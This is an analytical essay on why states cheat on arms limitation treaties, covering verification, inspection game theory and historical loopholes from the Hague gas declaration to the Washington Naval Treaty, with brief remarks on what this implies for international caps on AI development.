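# Why states cheat on arms control agreements, and what that means for limits on AI

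## What arms limitation treaties restrict, and what counts as cheating

An arms limitation agreement is a treaty or political commitment that caps or bans a kind of weapon, a facility or an activity. In antiquity, victors imposed such limits, as Rome did when it disarmed Carthage after the Punic Wars. The modern series of negotiated agreements began at The Hague in 1899, where governments promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. Later agreements covered battleships, nuclear tests, long-range missiles, biological weapons and tanks. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. RFE/RL's *New START* quotes a State Department official who said he knew of no informal agreement to keep its limits.

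Governments can sign the same arms control agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes the goals of disarmament (fewer weapons and weaker military lobbies), stability (fewer of the weapons that reward striking first) and advantage (tighter limits on a dangerous rival than on oneself). Every signatory of the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s sought an advantage within the limits, and Germany and Japan also sought one by breaking them.

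Researchers now study this history for guidance on limiting artificial intelligence (AI). A cap on AI development would raise an old arms control problem, because each government would need a way to know that its rivals were not secretly exceeding the cap.

### The parts of a limit

A treaty limit consists of an item, a definition of that item, a rule for counting it, a method of verification and a forum for disputes, and governments have argued over all five.

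An arms limitation treaty restricts only what its definitions cover. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a missile of the same range on a ship stayed legal. Range can at least be measured. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, without naming any organism. This definition doesn't go out of date, but it makes compliance depend on intent, and much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and forbidden uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 adds lists of chemicals that states must declare, but such lists can omit known weapons for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a treaty catalogue for the US Congress,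 member states added the Novichok nerve agents only in November 2019. Those agents date from the Cold War, and an attacker had used one in England in 2018.

A counting rule determines how weapons count toward a treaty's limits. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), counted launchers, so a missile with one warhead counted the same as a missile with several. It froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Congress objected to this gap and demanded equal limits in every later agreement.

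Disputes over what counts toward a treaty's limits can continue for years after negotiations end. In May 2021, according to the Russian outlet RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*, Russia accused the United States of exceeding New START's cap on launchers and bombers by 101. Most of the 101 were launchers and bombers that the United States had converted and no longer counted, but Russia did not accept the conversions.

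Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States can rely on national technical means, which are their own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, or agree to on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under set rules. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, ties this choice to the political climate in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). He points out that the SALT agreements of the tense 1970s used national technical means alone, while the INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty came during a thaw and set up routine inspections.

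Disputes usually go first to a consultative commission, where the parties raise compliance questions in private. The commission can clarify the treaty's text or settle a technical disagreement, but it cannot force a party to do anything, even attend. Russia, for example, stopped taking part in the commission of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE) in March 2015.

### The main agreements

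| Agreement | Dates | What it limited | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration on gas | 1899 | Use of projectiles designed solely to spread asphyxiating gas | None |
| Treaty of Versailles | 1919 | German army of 100,000; no tanks, submarines or military aircraft | Allied inspectors in Germany until 1927 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922–1936 | Battleship and carrier tonnage of five powers | Exchange of ship data, no inspection |
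| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war | None |
| London Naval Treaty | 1930–1936 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Exchange of ship data, no inspection |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | None in the text; parties used their own sensors |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
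| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | None |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Missile defences and their radars | National technical means |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974, in force 1990 | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Seismology; on-site measurement from 1990 |
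| SALT II | 1979, never in force | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | National technical means |
| INF Treaty | 1987–2019 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection until 2001, national technical means |
| CFE Treaty | 1990; Russia left in 2023 | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | Data exchange, on-site inspection |
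| START | 1991–2009 | Long-range nuclear weapons: 6,000 warheads, 1,600 missiles and bombers | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993, in force 1997 | All chemical weapons | Declarations, routine and short-notice inspection |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996, not in force | All nuclear explosions | Global sensor network; inspection only after entry into force |
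| New START | 2010–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 800 launchers and bombers | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means |

### Four kinds of conduct

People use the word "cheating" for both lawful and unlawful conduct. The mildest form is lawful circumvention, in which a state follows a treaty's text but defeats its purpose. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed camera planes over one another's territory. When the United States announced its withdrawal in 2020, officials complained that Russia might be photographing civilian infrastructure to target it, though one of them conceded that the flights broke no rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the official never explained what the pictures would add to those from Russian satellites. Ford cites a clause that allows the images to be used only for the treaty's purposes, but acknowledges that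 the State Department had never assessed whether Russia complied with it.

Cheating is harder to identify when the parties read a treaty's text differently. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States interprets the ban as covering any self-sustaining nuclear reaction, a standard that officials call "zero yield". In 2020 it found, as Ford quotes it, that some Russian experiments were inconsistent with "the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard". That wording leaves open whether Russia was following the same standard.

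A violation is any breach of a binding obligation, even an open or unintended one. Russia and the United States both openly missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, after delays that American officials attributed to environmental rules and local objections. Both countries violated the treaty, but few people would call either delay cheating. Under treaty law, a serious enough violation is a material breach, which entitles the other party to suspend or end the agreement. The United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in 2018 over a cruise missile, and left the treaty in August 2019.

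Open withdrawal is normally lawful, because most arms treaties contain an exit clause. The legality of suspension is more doubtful. Russia "suspended" the CFE Treaty in 2007 and New START in 2023, and the United States replied both times that no such right existed. But the United States suspended its own CFE obligations in December 2023, citing a fundamental change of circumstances. It also withheld data, notifications and access for inspectors under New START. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) describes these steps as lawful countermeasures to Russian violations. By then the two governments were withholding much the same things from each other. The United States argues that its steps were lawful because Russia had stopped first and because they were proportionate and reversible.

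### Compliance and adherence

The State Department uses "violation" and "compliance" only for binding agreements. It uses "adherence" for political commitments, which create no duty in international law. For example, it finds that Russia is "not adhering" to all of its pledges under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, parallel commitments made in 1991 and 1992 to cut short-range nuclear weapons. When the facts or the law are uncertain, the department records a "concern" instead of making a finding.

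American officials did not always distinguish between the terms. Ford notes that their 1984 report assessed Soviet "violations" of both legal obligations and political commitments, so a tally of American findings across the decades would mix two standards.

Governments sometimes choose the weaker form deliberately. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed as a political agreement, so it did not need a vote in the US Senate. The main international texts on AI so far are also political commitments. One is an American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Its first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the current version leaves that out.

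Treaties that a state has signed but not ratified fall between the two categories. The state must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the detailed limits do not yet bind it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether tougher verification discourages states from ratifying and found no significant relationship. That is mildly encouraging, but they measured toughness by counting verification mechanisms, which is a crude proxy, and governments rarely sign treaties whose inspections they find unacceptable.

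### Loopholes, new labels and denials

A state abuses a loophole when it does something the text of an agreement does not forbid in order to gain what the agreement was meant to prevent. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German artillery in detail but did not mention rockets, and in the early 1930s the German army paid for rocket research.

Redefinition means claiming that an item the treaty's text limits belongs to another category. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty banned early-warning radars. It said the radar was for tracking satellites until its foreign minister admitted "a clear violation".

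A state that issues a blanket denial rejects the entire accusation, whatever the evidence, and offers no facts that could settle it. Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad denied ever using chemical weapons and blamed the opposition, even as international investigators found evidence of chemical attacks.

### Why no one knows how often states cheat

Many arms control agreements gave nobody the job of checking compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. The strongest agreements let an independent body confirm what states report. Next come those with self-reporting, then those that provide only for consultation, and finally those with no oversight at all. This last group was the largest, at nearly 40% of the agreements.

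The figure deserves some caution. It comes from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, at which about 60 professionals and students worked with a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the paper introducing that database as forthcoming. A heading in the analysis describes the result as 40% of "all regulated weapons", but it is 40% of agreements, and a minor accord counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The classification also looks inconsistent in places. Wan and colleagues include SALT in the golden age of independent inspection, although it relied on each side's own satellites. States can also monitor compliance with a treaty that has no verification clause, as they did with the 1963 test ban. The safer reading is that a large minority of agreements contain no means of checking compliance.

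Nobody can reliably calculate how often states cheat, because violations that stay hidden are never counted. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites every year and missed almost all of a large covert programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost a war. Other programmes may have gone unnoticed because no war exposed them, and nobody knows how many. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent states that were careless, unlucky or defeated.

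The count also includes false alarms. In reports from 1984, 1985 and 1988, the United States said it suspected that Soviet underground tests were breaching the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. According to Ford, joint measurements with Soviet scientists later showed that the Soviets had not been cheating. Ford's account is more credible because the rest of the paper makes a case against Moscow.

Many of the public findings come from a rival government. The American compliance reports began in 1984 and at first covered only the Soviet Union. The 2025 edition finds the United States in compliance with all its obligations and moves some findings on other countries to secret annexes. Readers outside government often cannot check the evidence, a complaint that the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made about the 2020 edition. Such findings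 can still be correct, as the Soviet government confirmed in the case of Krasnoyarsk, but an accusation by an interested party is weaker evidence than an admission or an international inspection.

A current dispute shows how hard it may be for outsiders to determine whether a state has cheated. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. They cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in Washington that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's ambassador called the charge completely unfounded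 and a pretext for new American tests.

Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reports that the head of the international test-ban monitoring organisation said it had identified no event matching a nuclear test that day, and that later analyses had not established one either. His statement does not clear China, because the US claims that China muffled the blast to hide it from seismometers. China's denial is weak evidence either way, since an innocent government and a guilty one would both issue it. Even proof of a test would not establish a breach of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's prohibition, because the prohibition is not yet in force. In the State Department's terms, the charge would concern China's adherence to its testing moratorium.

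## What a state gains and risks by cheating

A government tempted to cheat on an arms limit must weigh what it would gain by succeeding against what it would lose if others found out and punished it. Game theorists have studied this choice since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first work. Their models are crude but useful for identifying the quantities that matter. One of these is the chance that anyone will act once a violation is discovered, which has little to do with inspection.

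### The deterrence condition

The basic calculation appears in a survey by the German mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus, Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A state that complies has a payoff of zero. A state that cheats gains an amount G if it succeeds and loses an amount L if others catch and punish it. With a detection probability of p, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

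and cheating pays as long as

p < G/(G + L).

Suppose that G is 4 and L is 6. The threshold is then 0.4, so the state can expect to gain from cheating only if p is lower than that. At p = 0.3 it can expect to gain 1, and at p = 0.5 it can expect to lose 1. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, but they would have to catch two in three if the forbidden weapon were worth 12 instead of 4.

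Under Avenhaus's condition, detection always leads to punishment, but governments sometimes learn of a violation and do nothing. Let q be the probability that detection leads to punishment, and assume that a state keeps its whole gain if nobody punishes it. The state then expects to gain by cheating while p × q is below G/(G + L). With the same values for G and L, p × q must reach 0.4 to deter cheating. If other governments punish half of the violations they detect (q = 0.5), p must reach 0.8. If they punish 40% (q = 0.4), detection must be certain, and if they punish a smaller share, even certain detection does not deter cheating. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in 1961, when he asked what would come after detection.

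The assumption that an unpunished cheat keeps all its gains is a strong one, because exposure often allows the rival to build a counter to the new weapon. L should include that response even if nobody calls it a punishment.

The speed of detection also affects how large a penalty is needed to deter cheating. In another of Avenhaus's models, a violator's gain grows with the detection lag, the time from the start of a violation until another party knows of it. Inspectors find any violation at the end of each year, so without earlier visits the penalty must exceed a full year's gain. One reliable visit at mid-year halves the necessary penalty, because no violation can then stay hidden for more than six months. If the state cannot tell when the visit will come or whether it has already happened, the necessary penalty falls further, to about 37% of a year's gain by his formulas.

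No government can put reliable numbers into these formulas. Nelson (2018) points out in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that in arms control the probabilities are often missing, or analysts supply them subjectively. The state's decision also depends on its own estimates of p and q. A government that overrates its ability to hide a factory may cheat even though inspectors will find the factory.

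### The inspection game

Inspectors can't check everything, and a state can adapt to their habits. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modeled this as a game for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the game, the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events in a fixed period, such as products from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban.

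*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution, which a small case can illustrate. There are two periods, the inspector has one visit, and the state wants to commit one violation. Success is worth 1 to the state, getting caught is worth −1, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. If the inspector always came in the same period, the state would cheat in the other, so both sides have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the inspector comes in the first period with probability 1/3, and the state cheats in the first period with probability 1/3. As a result, the state gets away with a violation four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and complies throughout in the other four.

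Avenhaus's example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich shows why the rate of cheating stays above zero. Suppose a fare is €2, the fine is €40, and checking one passenger costs €1. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, the expected fine equals the fare, so passengers have no reason to prefer paying or dodging. The operator breaks even on its checks when 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket. If fewer people cheated, the checks would lose money, the operator would cut them back, and cheating would rise again. The equilibrium rate of cheating is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so it never falls to zero while inspection costs anything.

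Arms inspectors aren't funded by fines, and Avenhaus leaves the cost of inspection out of his arms control model. In that model, full compliance is an equilibrium once p is high enough. But false alarms, such as those over Soviet underground tests in the 1980s, lead to some cheating again, because an inspector who expects to be penalized for wrong accusations has a reason to inspect less often.

The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector can get around this problem by committing in advance to a random schedule and being unable to back out of it. The state then does best to comply for as long as inspections remain. In the two-period example, it violates only if the inspector has already used up the visit, which happens one time in three. This is a good argument for writing inspection quotas into a treaty, where governments can't easily reduce them to save money or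 for diplomatic convenience. It also suggests that a state will be tempted to cheat if the quota runs out before the limit does.

### Why states refuse the inspections that would catch cheats

With enough inspectors, p could come close to 1 at a cost far below that of an arms race, but governments rarely agree to this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they refuse mainly because inspectors would also learn other military information. For example, someone who searches a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

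An arms control agreement has to give the inspecting state enough access to catch cheating, while leaving the inspected state enough secrecy that its rival won't be tempted to use the findings to attack or outbuild it. If the inspecting state needs more access than the inspected state can safely grant, no agreement is possible.

In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would arm no faster than it would without a treaty, and its rival would respond no more slowly. Temptation alone therefore cannot explain why agreements are rare, but it does determine how much access a deal needs. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the military balance less.

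Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

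In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The negotiators later found a design that revealed less. It gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the details of permitted ones.

Iraq shows how the same fear can make a state look as if it is cheating when it is not. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Because a state may refuse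 an inspection to protect its leader, refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

The theory is hard to apply because outsiders can't easily tell a real security fear from an excuse. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the Soviet leadership concluded in the 1980s that its military opposed inspections mostly to cover up bureaucratic excess and incompetence. A cheating state will also say that inspectors are spies. But the theory explains why governments sign treaties with gaps in their monitoring. They often want p to stay below 1 to protect their own secrets.

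### Do states cheat on purpose?

The models above assume that states break treaties deliberately. In *On Compliance*, two American lawyers, Chayes and Chayes (1993), doubt that violations are usually deliberate. They expect states to keep most of their promises, partly because reweighing the pros and cons every day would waste officials' time. States also help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms reflect their interests to some degree, and officials generally accept that law binds them. Scholars who share this view are known as the managerial school. They trace most failures to ambiguous treaty language, governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and delays and social or economic changes outside a government's control. Their remedies are talks, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

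Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they assume states tend to comply and have not shown it. Their opponents, the enforcement school, agree that states generally comply, but argue that states may choose to sign only treaties that require little of them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

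Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by breaking it, and the heavier the punishment must be to deter cheating. In their model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs, the threat of retaliation for two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

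The SALT agreements fit this account well. SALT I's launcher freeze roughly matched what each side already had or was building. SALT II would have allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to grow by 40%, and total nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Neither side had to be threatened much to stay within such limits.

The INF, CFE and START treaties are a harder test for the enforcement school, because they required deep cuts and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer", and suggest that the cuts look deep only in comparison with a Soviet system that was disappearing. This is unconvincing for the INF Treaty, because the Soviet Union still existed when it finished destroying its missiles under that treaty in 1991. A better defence is that each side could have punished cheating by arming again, even without a penalty clause. This supports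 the school's theory but also makes it hard to disprove, because almost any treaty between rivals carries such a threat.

The managerial school does explain some arms control cases. Russia and the United States missed the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons because of delays and practical difficulties. Their dispute over converted launchers under New START was partly about what the treaty's text required. But ambiguity and incapacity do not explain Germany's secret rearmament or the Soviet biological weapons programme, both of which officials organised and concealed for years.

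Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty to make the same point. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000. The article also lists the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, but it should not count because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Although a ship can come out heavier than its designers intended, a state that announces a false weight does so deliberately.

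The naval record also casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's description of these limits as easy to monitor without inspections. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations. Spies could count ships, but Coe and Vaynman concede that they would miss small excesses in tonnage. Coe and Vaynman reply that governments at the time considered such excesses marginal.

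The managerial and enforcement schools are closer than they sound. Chayes and Chayes argue that a Soviet missile defence built in violation of the ABM Treaty would have provoked a far broader hostile American reaction than the same system built legally. In the deterrence condition, the treaty itself raises L. The schools disagree mainly about how often states cheat deliberately and what to do about it. The managerial school better explains late or disputed compliance, while the enforcement school better explains large secret programmes, which did the most to defeat the limits.

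### Motives for cheating

Some governments cheat because they expect their rivals to. Such a government may prefer that everyone complies, but it doesn't want to be the only one that does. Former participants in the Soviet biological weapons programme have said they assumed the Americans had one too. Better monitoring can weaken this motive if the rival is complying and can show it.

A more cautious state with the same worry may hedge. It does not want the forbidden weapon now, but it wants to be able to build it quickly if circumstances change. Iraq dismantled its programmes after 1991 but kept the scientists who could restart them. Much hedging is legal, since few treaties can forbid a country to employ physicists. Other states may find it hard to tell whether a country is hedging or preparing to break the treaty.

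Pressure to cheat may also come from inside the government. The armed services and the arms industry can lose money and influence when a treaty cancels a weapon. Chayes and Chayes observe that officials who oppose a treaty usually fight it by disputing what particular words mean. A head of government may therefore end up with a violation that began as a ministry's loose reading of the text.

States that signed under duress have a different reason to cheat, because they never accepted the limit as fair. Chayes and Chayes argue that if violations are widespread, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of the states bound by it. The Treaty of Versailles is the standard example. Compliance then depends almost entirely on the victor's power to inspect and punish, which tends to fade. By the time Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, British officials had already begun to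 worry about what they would no longer be able to see.

Finally, a state may want superiority. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the American-led order and won't accept any meaningful limit on the forces they need for that. His article is advocacy, and it doesn't easily explain why ambitious states sign limits and sometimes keep them. *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control* (Averch 1963), another RAND study, offers one explanation, which is that a Soviet Union seeking superiority could rationally accept limits, even with adequate inspection, if new weapons were making part of its existing force superfluous. Compliance with such a treaty would reveal little about the state's intentions.

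### Cheating instead of withdrawing

Most arms treaties allow a party to leave, so a state that wants a forbidden weapon could give notice and build it legally, but the notice would warn everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that openly ends monitoring faces an immediate response, while one that cheats in secret may finish arming before its rival responds. Ending monitoring openly has an advantage only when inspections have exposed the state to attack, because the state can shut the inspectors out before its rival acts.

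Secret cheating also keeps the other side bound. In *Arms Control*, a 2014 opinion article, Schneider argues that Russia violated the INF Treaty instead of withdrawing from it because the United States would keep complying while the treaty stood. He says that Russia first tested the disputed missile in 2007, six years after the treaty's inspections had ended. Russia denied any violation, and Schneider offers no evidence of what its leaders were thinking, but his explanation fits the incentives. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2019.

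The deterrence condition can include the option to withdraw. With G at 4 and L at 6, the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 10pq. If open withdrawal is worth 1 to the same state, after allowing for its rivals' response, cheating is the better option only while p × q is below 0.3, compared with 0.4 when leaving was impossible. An easy exit removes some of the incentive to cheat, but only by letting the state arm openly. The Versailles treaty gave Germany no exit clause. Japan cheated on the Washington treaty by building oversized cruisers while it was in force, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave.

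### Choosing a method

How a government evades a limit depends largely on what others can see. It cannot hide a battleship or a giant radar for long, so it needs a legal argument for building one. If it finds a loophole, detection hardly matters, because the other parties have no violation to punish and q is close to zero. But the state gets only what the drafters left open, as the German army did with rockets.

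Redefining an item is useful when the treaty clearly covers it and others can see it. American satellites could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk but could not show what it was for. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, which shifted the dispute to Soviet intentions and gave other governments a reason to put off a response.

Concealment suits smaller or dual-use activities, such as laboratory work, for which p is low. It carries the greatest risk if it fails, because a secret programme is hard to pass off as a misunderstanding. A state that is caught can still reduce q with a blanket denial, which is easy to issue and leaves the accusers to prove their case to governments that may not want to act.

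Bureaucratic habits also favour legal arguments over secret violations. Chayes and Chayes note that anyone who proposes an outright breach has a lot of persuading to do. The organisers of a secret programme may have to hide it from colleagues in their own government as well as from foreign inspectors.

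## Exploiting loopholes in the treaty text

A government that wants to evade a limit without breaking the law looks for a useful weapon that the treaty's definitions leave out. It then moves money and engineers to that weapon. If other governments protest, it cites the treaty's exact wording.

Some gaps exist because the drafters did not foresee an invention. Others exist because the negotiators could not agree on how to close them, which makes it harder to accuse a state of cheating when it later uses one.

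### Chlorine at Ypres

The 1899 Hague *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, commits its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a front of about six kilometres and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. The cylinders were not projectiles, and HistoryNet, a popular history site, concludes that the attack did not violate the declaration's express wording.

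The word "sole" left another gap. German lawyers later argued that a shell which also scattered metal fragments had more than one object and was therefore legal. Britain's notice joining the declaration in August 1907, kept by its foreign ministry (FCDO, 1907), quotes the promise without the word "sole". The German reading had a basis in the French original, which has *but unique* ("sole aim"), but a British officer with only the English version would not have known that.

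The loophole probably did not lead Germany to choose cylinders. According to *Gas Warfare*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the German army first fired shells filled with irritants, at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and at Bolimów in January 1915. The shells had little effect, so the army looked for another way to deliver gas. Later in the war, armies delivered most gas by artillery and mortar. If German commanders had chosen cylinders to comply with the declaration, they would have had to keep using them.

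The legal historian Miloš Vec finds in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017) that German officials justified the attack in legal terms only afterwards. The chemist Fritz Haber, who directed the gas programme, claimed in 1923 that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, had personally checked that gas was legal. But no surviving document shows why Germany decided to use it. German officials also called the attack a reprisal for French use of gas. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act committed in response to an enemy's illegal act, so this defence conceded that the ban applied.

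The Hague rules on land warfare separately prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons", so even a perfect loophole in the declaration would not have settled whether the attack was legal. German authors replied that gas was not poison. A French law professor, Antoine Pillet, gave them some support in 1918, when he wrote that the poison rule covered only liquids and solids because another text dealt with gas. On that view, neither rule covered gas released from a cylinder. But in 1905 another French professor, Frantz Despagnet, had already compared poisoning the air with gas to poisoning water. Vec declines to decide the controversy in retrospect, though he calls the German arguments inconsistent and questionable. The plain meaning of "poison" surely includes chlorine, so the attack was probably illegal whatever the declaration allowed.

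The declaration also had two "exit" clauses, as NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, calls them. It applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed once a state that had not joined entered such a war. The United States never joined, so under the text's literal terms the ban had ended by April 1917, when the Americans entered the war.

### Rockets under the Treaty of Versailles

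The Treaty of Versailles allowed the German army 204 light field guns and 84 light howitzers, but no heavy field artillery. Its language on gas was broader, prohibiting the manufacture of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The treaty had no similar catch-all for weapons that could replace heavy guns.

Karl Becker, an artillery officer who had worked on the gun that shelled Paris in 1918, thought rockets might replace it. Around 1930 his section of the army's ordnance office began to study them, and in late 1932 it hired a young engineer, Wernher von Braun. Two of his small rockets flew to a height of about two kilometres in December 1934. Hitler repudiated the treaty's military clauses three months later. The programme later produced the V-2, which could carry about a tonne of explosive some 300 kilometres. Germany fired V-2s at London and other cities from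 September 1944.

The treaty's omission of rockets mattered less than its reputation as the classic loophole suggests. Article 168 allowed Germany to manufacture "arms, munitions, or any war material" only in factories that the Allies had approved, so producing rockets for the army would arguably have needed Allied consent. The army was also secretly developing tanks and other weapons that the treaty plainly banned, so it would probably have pursued rockets even if the treaty had named them. The omission did make the work easier to defend, and it meant that Allied officials had no list of rocket parts to look for.

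### Cruisers and carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty capped each power's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. For other warships, it set only a maximum size of 10,000 tons and a maximum gun calibre of 8 inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). A navy could build as many of these ships as it could afford.

The negotiators knew this. France had refused low limits on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships that would hunt them. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute became so heated that the conference dropped every limit on the number and total tonnage of such vessels. The conference based the size limit on Britain's Hawkins class of cruisers.

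The treaty stopped a race in battleships but helped start one in large cruisers, as its maximum for cruisers soon became the standard. Most cruisers built during the First World War were much smaller and carried 6-inch guns, but in the 1920s all five powers laid down ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits, and in 1929 the US Congress authorised fifteen more large cruisers.

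The United States fell behind mainly because Congress paid for few of these cruisers until 1929. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, instead blames American naivety and a lack of enforcement. He writes that American officials assumed the battleship ratio would also apply to smaller ships, and that by 1930 the United States had lost overall naval parity with Britain and its superiority over Japan. But the conference had discussed and dropped limits on smaller ships, so American officials could hardly have assumed such limits existed. Enforcement would not have helped either, since the treaty allowed these cruisers.

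The United States used the treaty's wording to its advantage when building its first large carriers. The treaty limited a carrier to 27,000 tons, but let each power build two of up to 33,000 tons from battleship or battlecruiser hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. The Americans chose two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and struggled to meet the limit. Designers even proposed removing half of the machinery, according to *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017) on Warship Projects, a ship design blog. The navy instead relied on a clause about modernising old ships, which let the parties add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to each ship in their "existing tonnage". This allowed the carriers to weigh 36,000 tons.

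This reading was weak. The clause covered the reconstruction of ships that the treaty let each power retain, and these two hulls would have been scrapped if the navy had not converted them. Their protection was part of the conversion, not a later addition. The 33,000-ton limit was also specifically for converted hulls, and it would have meant little if every conversion brought another 3,000 tons. The best defence of the reading is that the Americans did not hide it, since the navy kept listing the ships at 33,000 tons with a note that this left out the allowance. Downs and colleagues, who count the excess as a violation, are probably right about the law, but disclosing the allowance in a note is different from announcing false tonnage figures, as other navies did.

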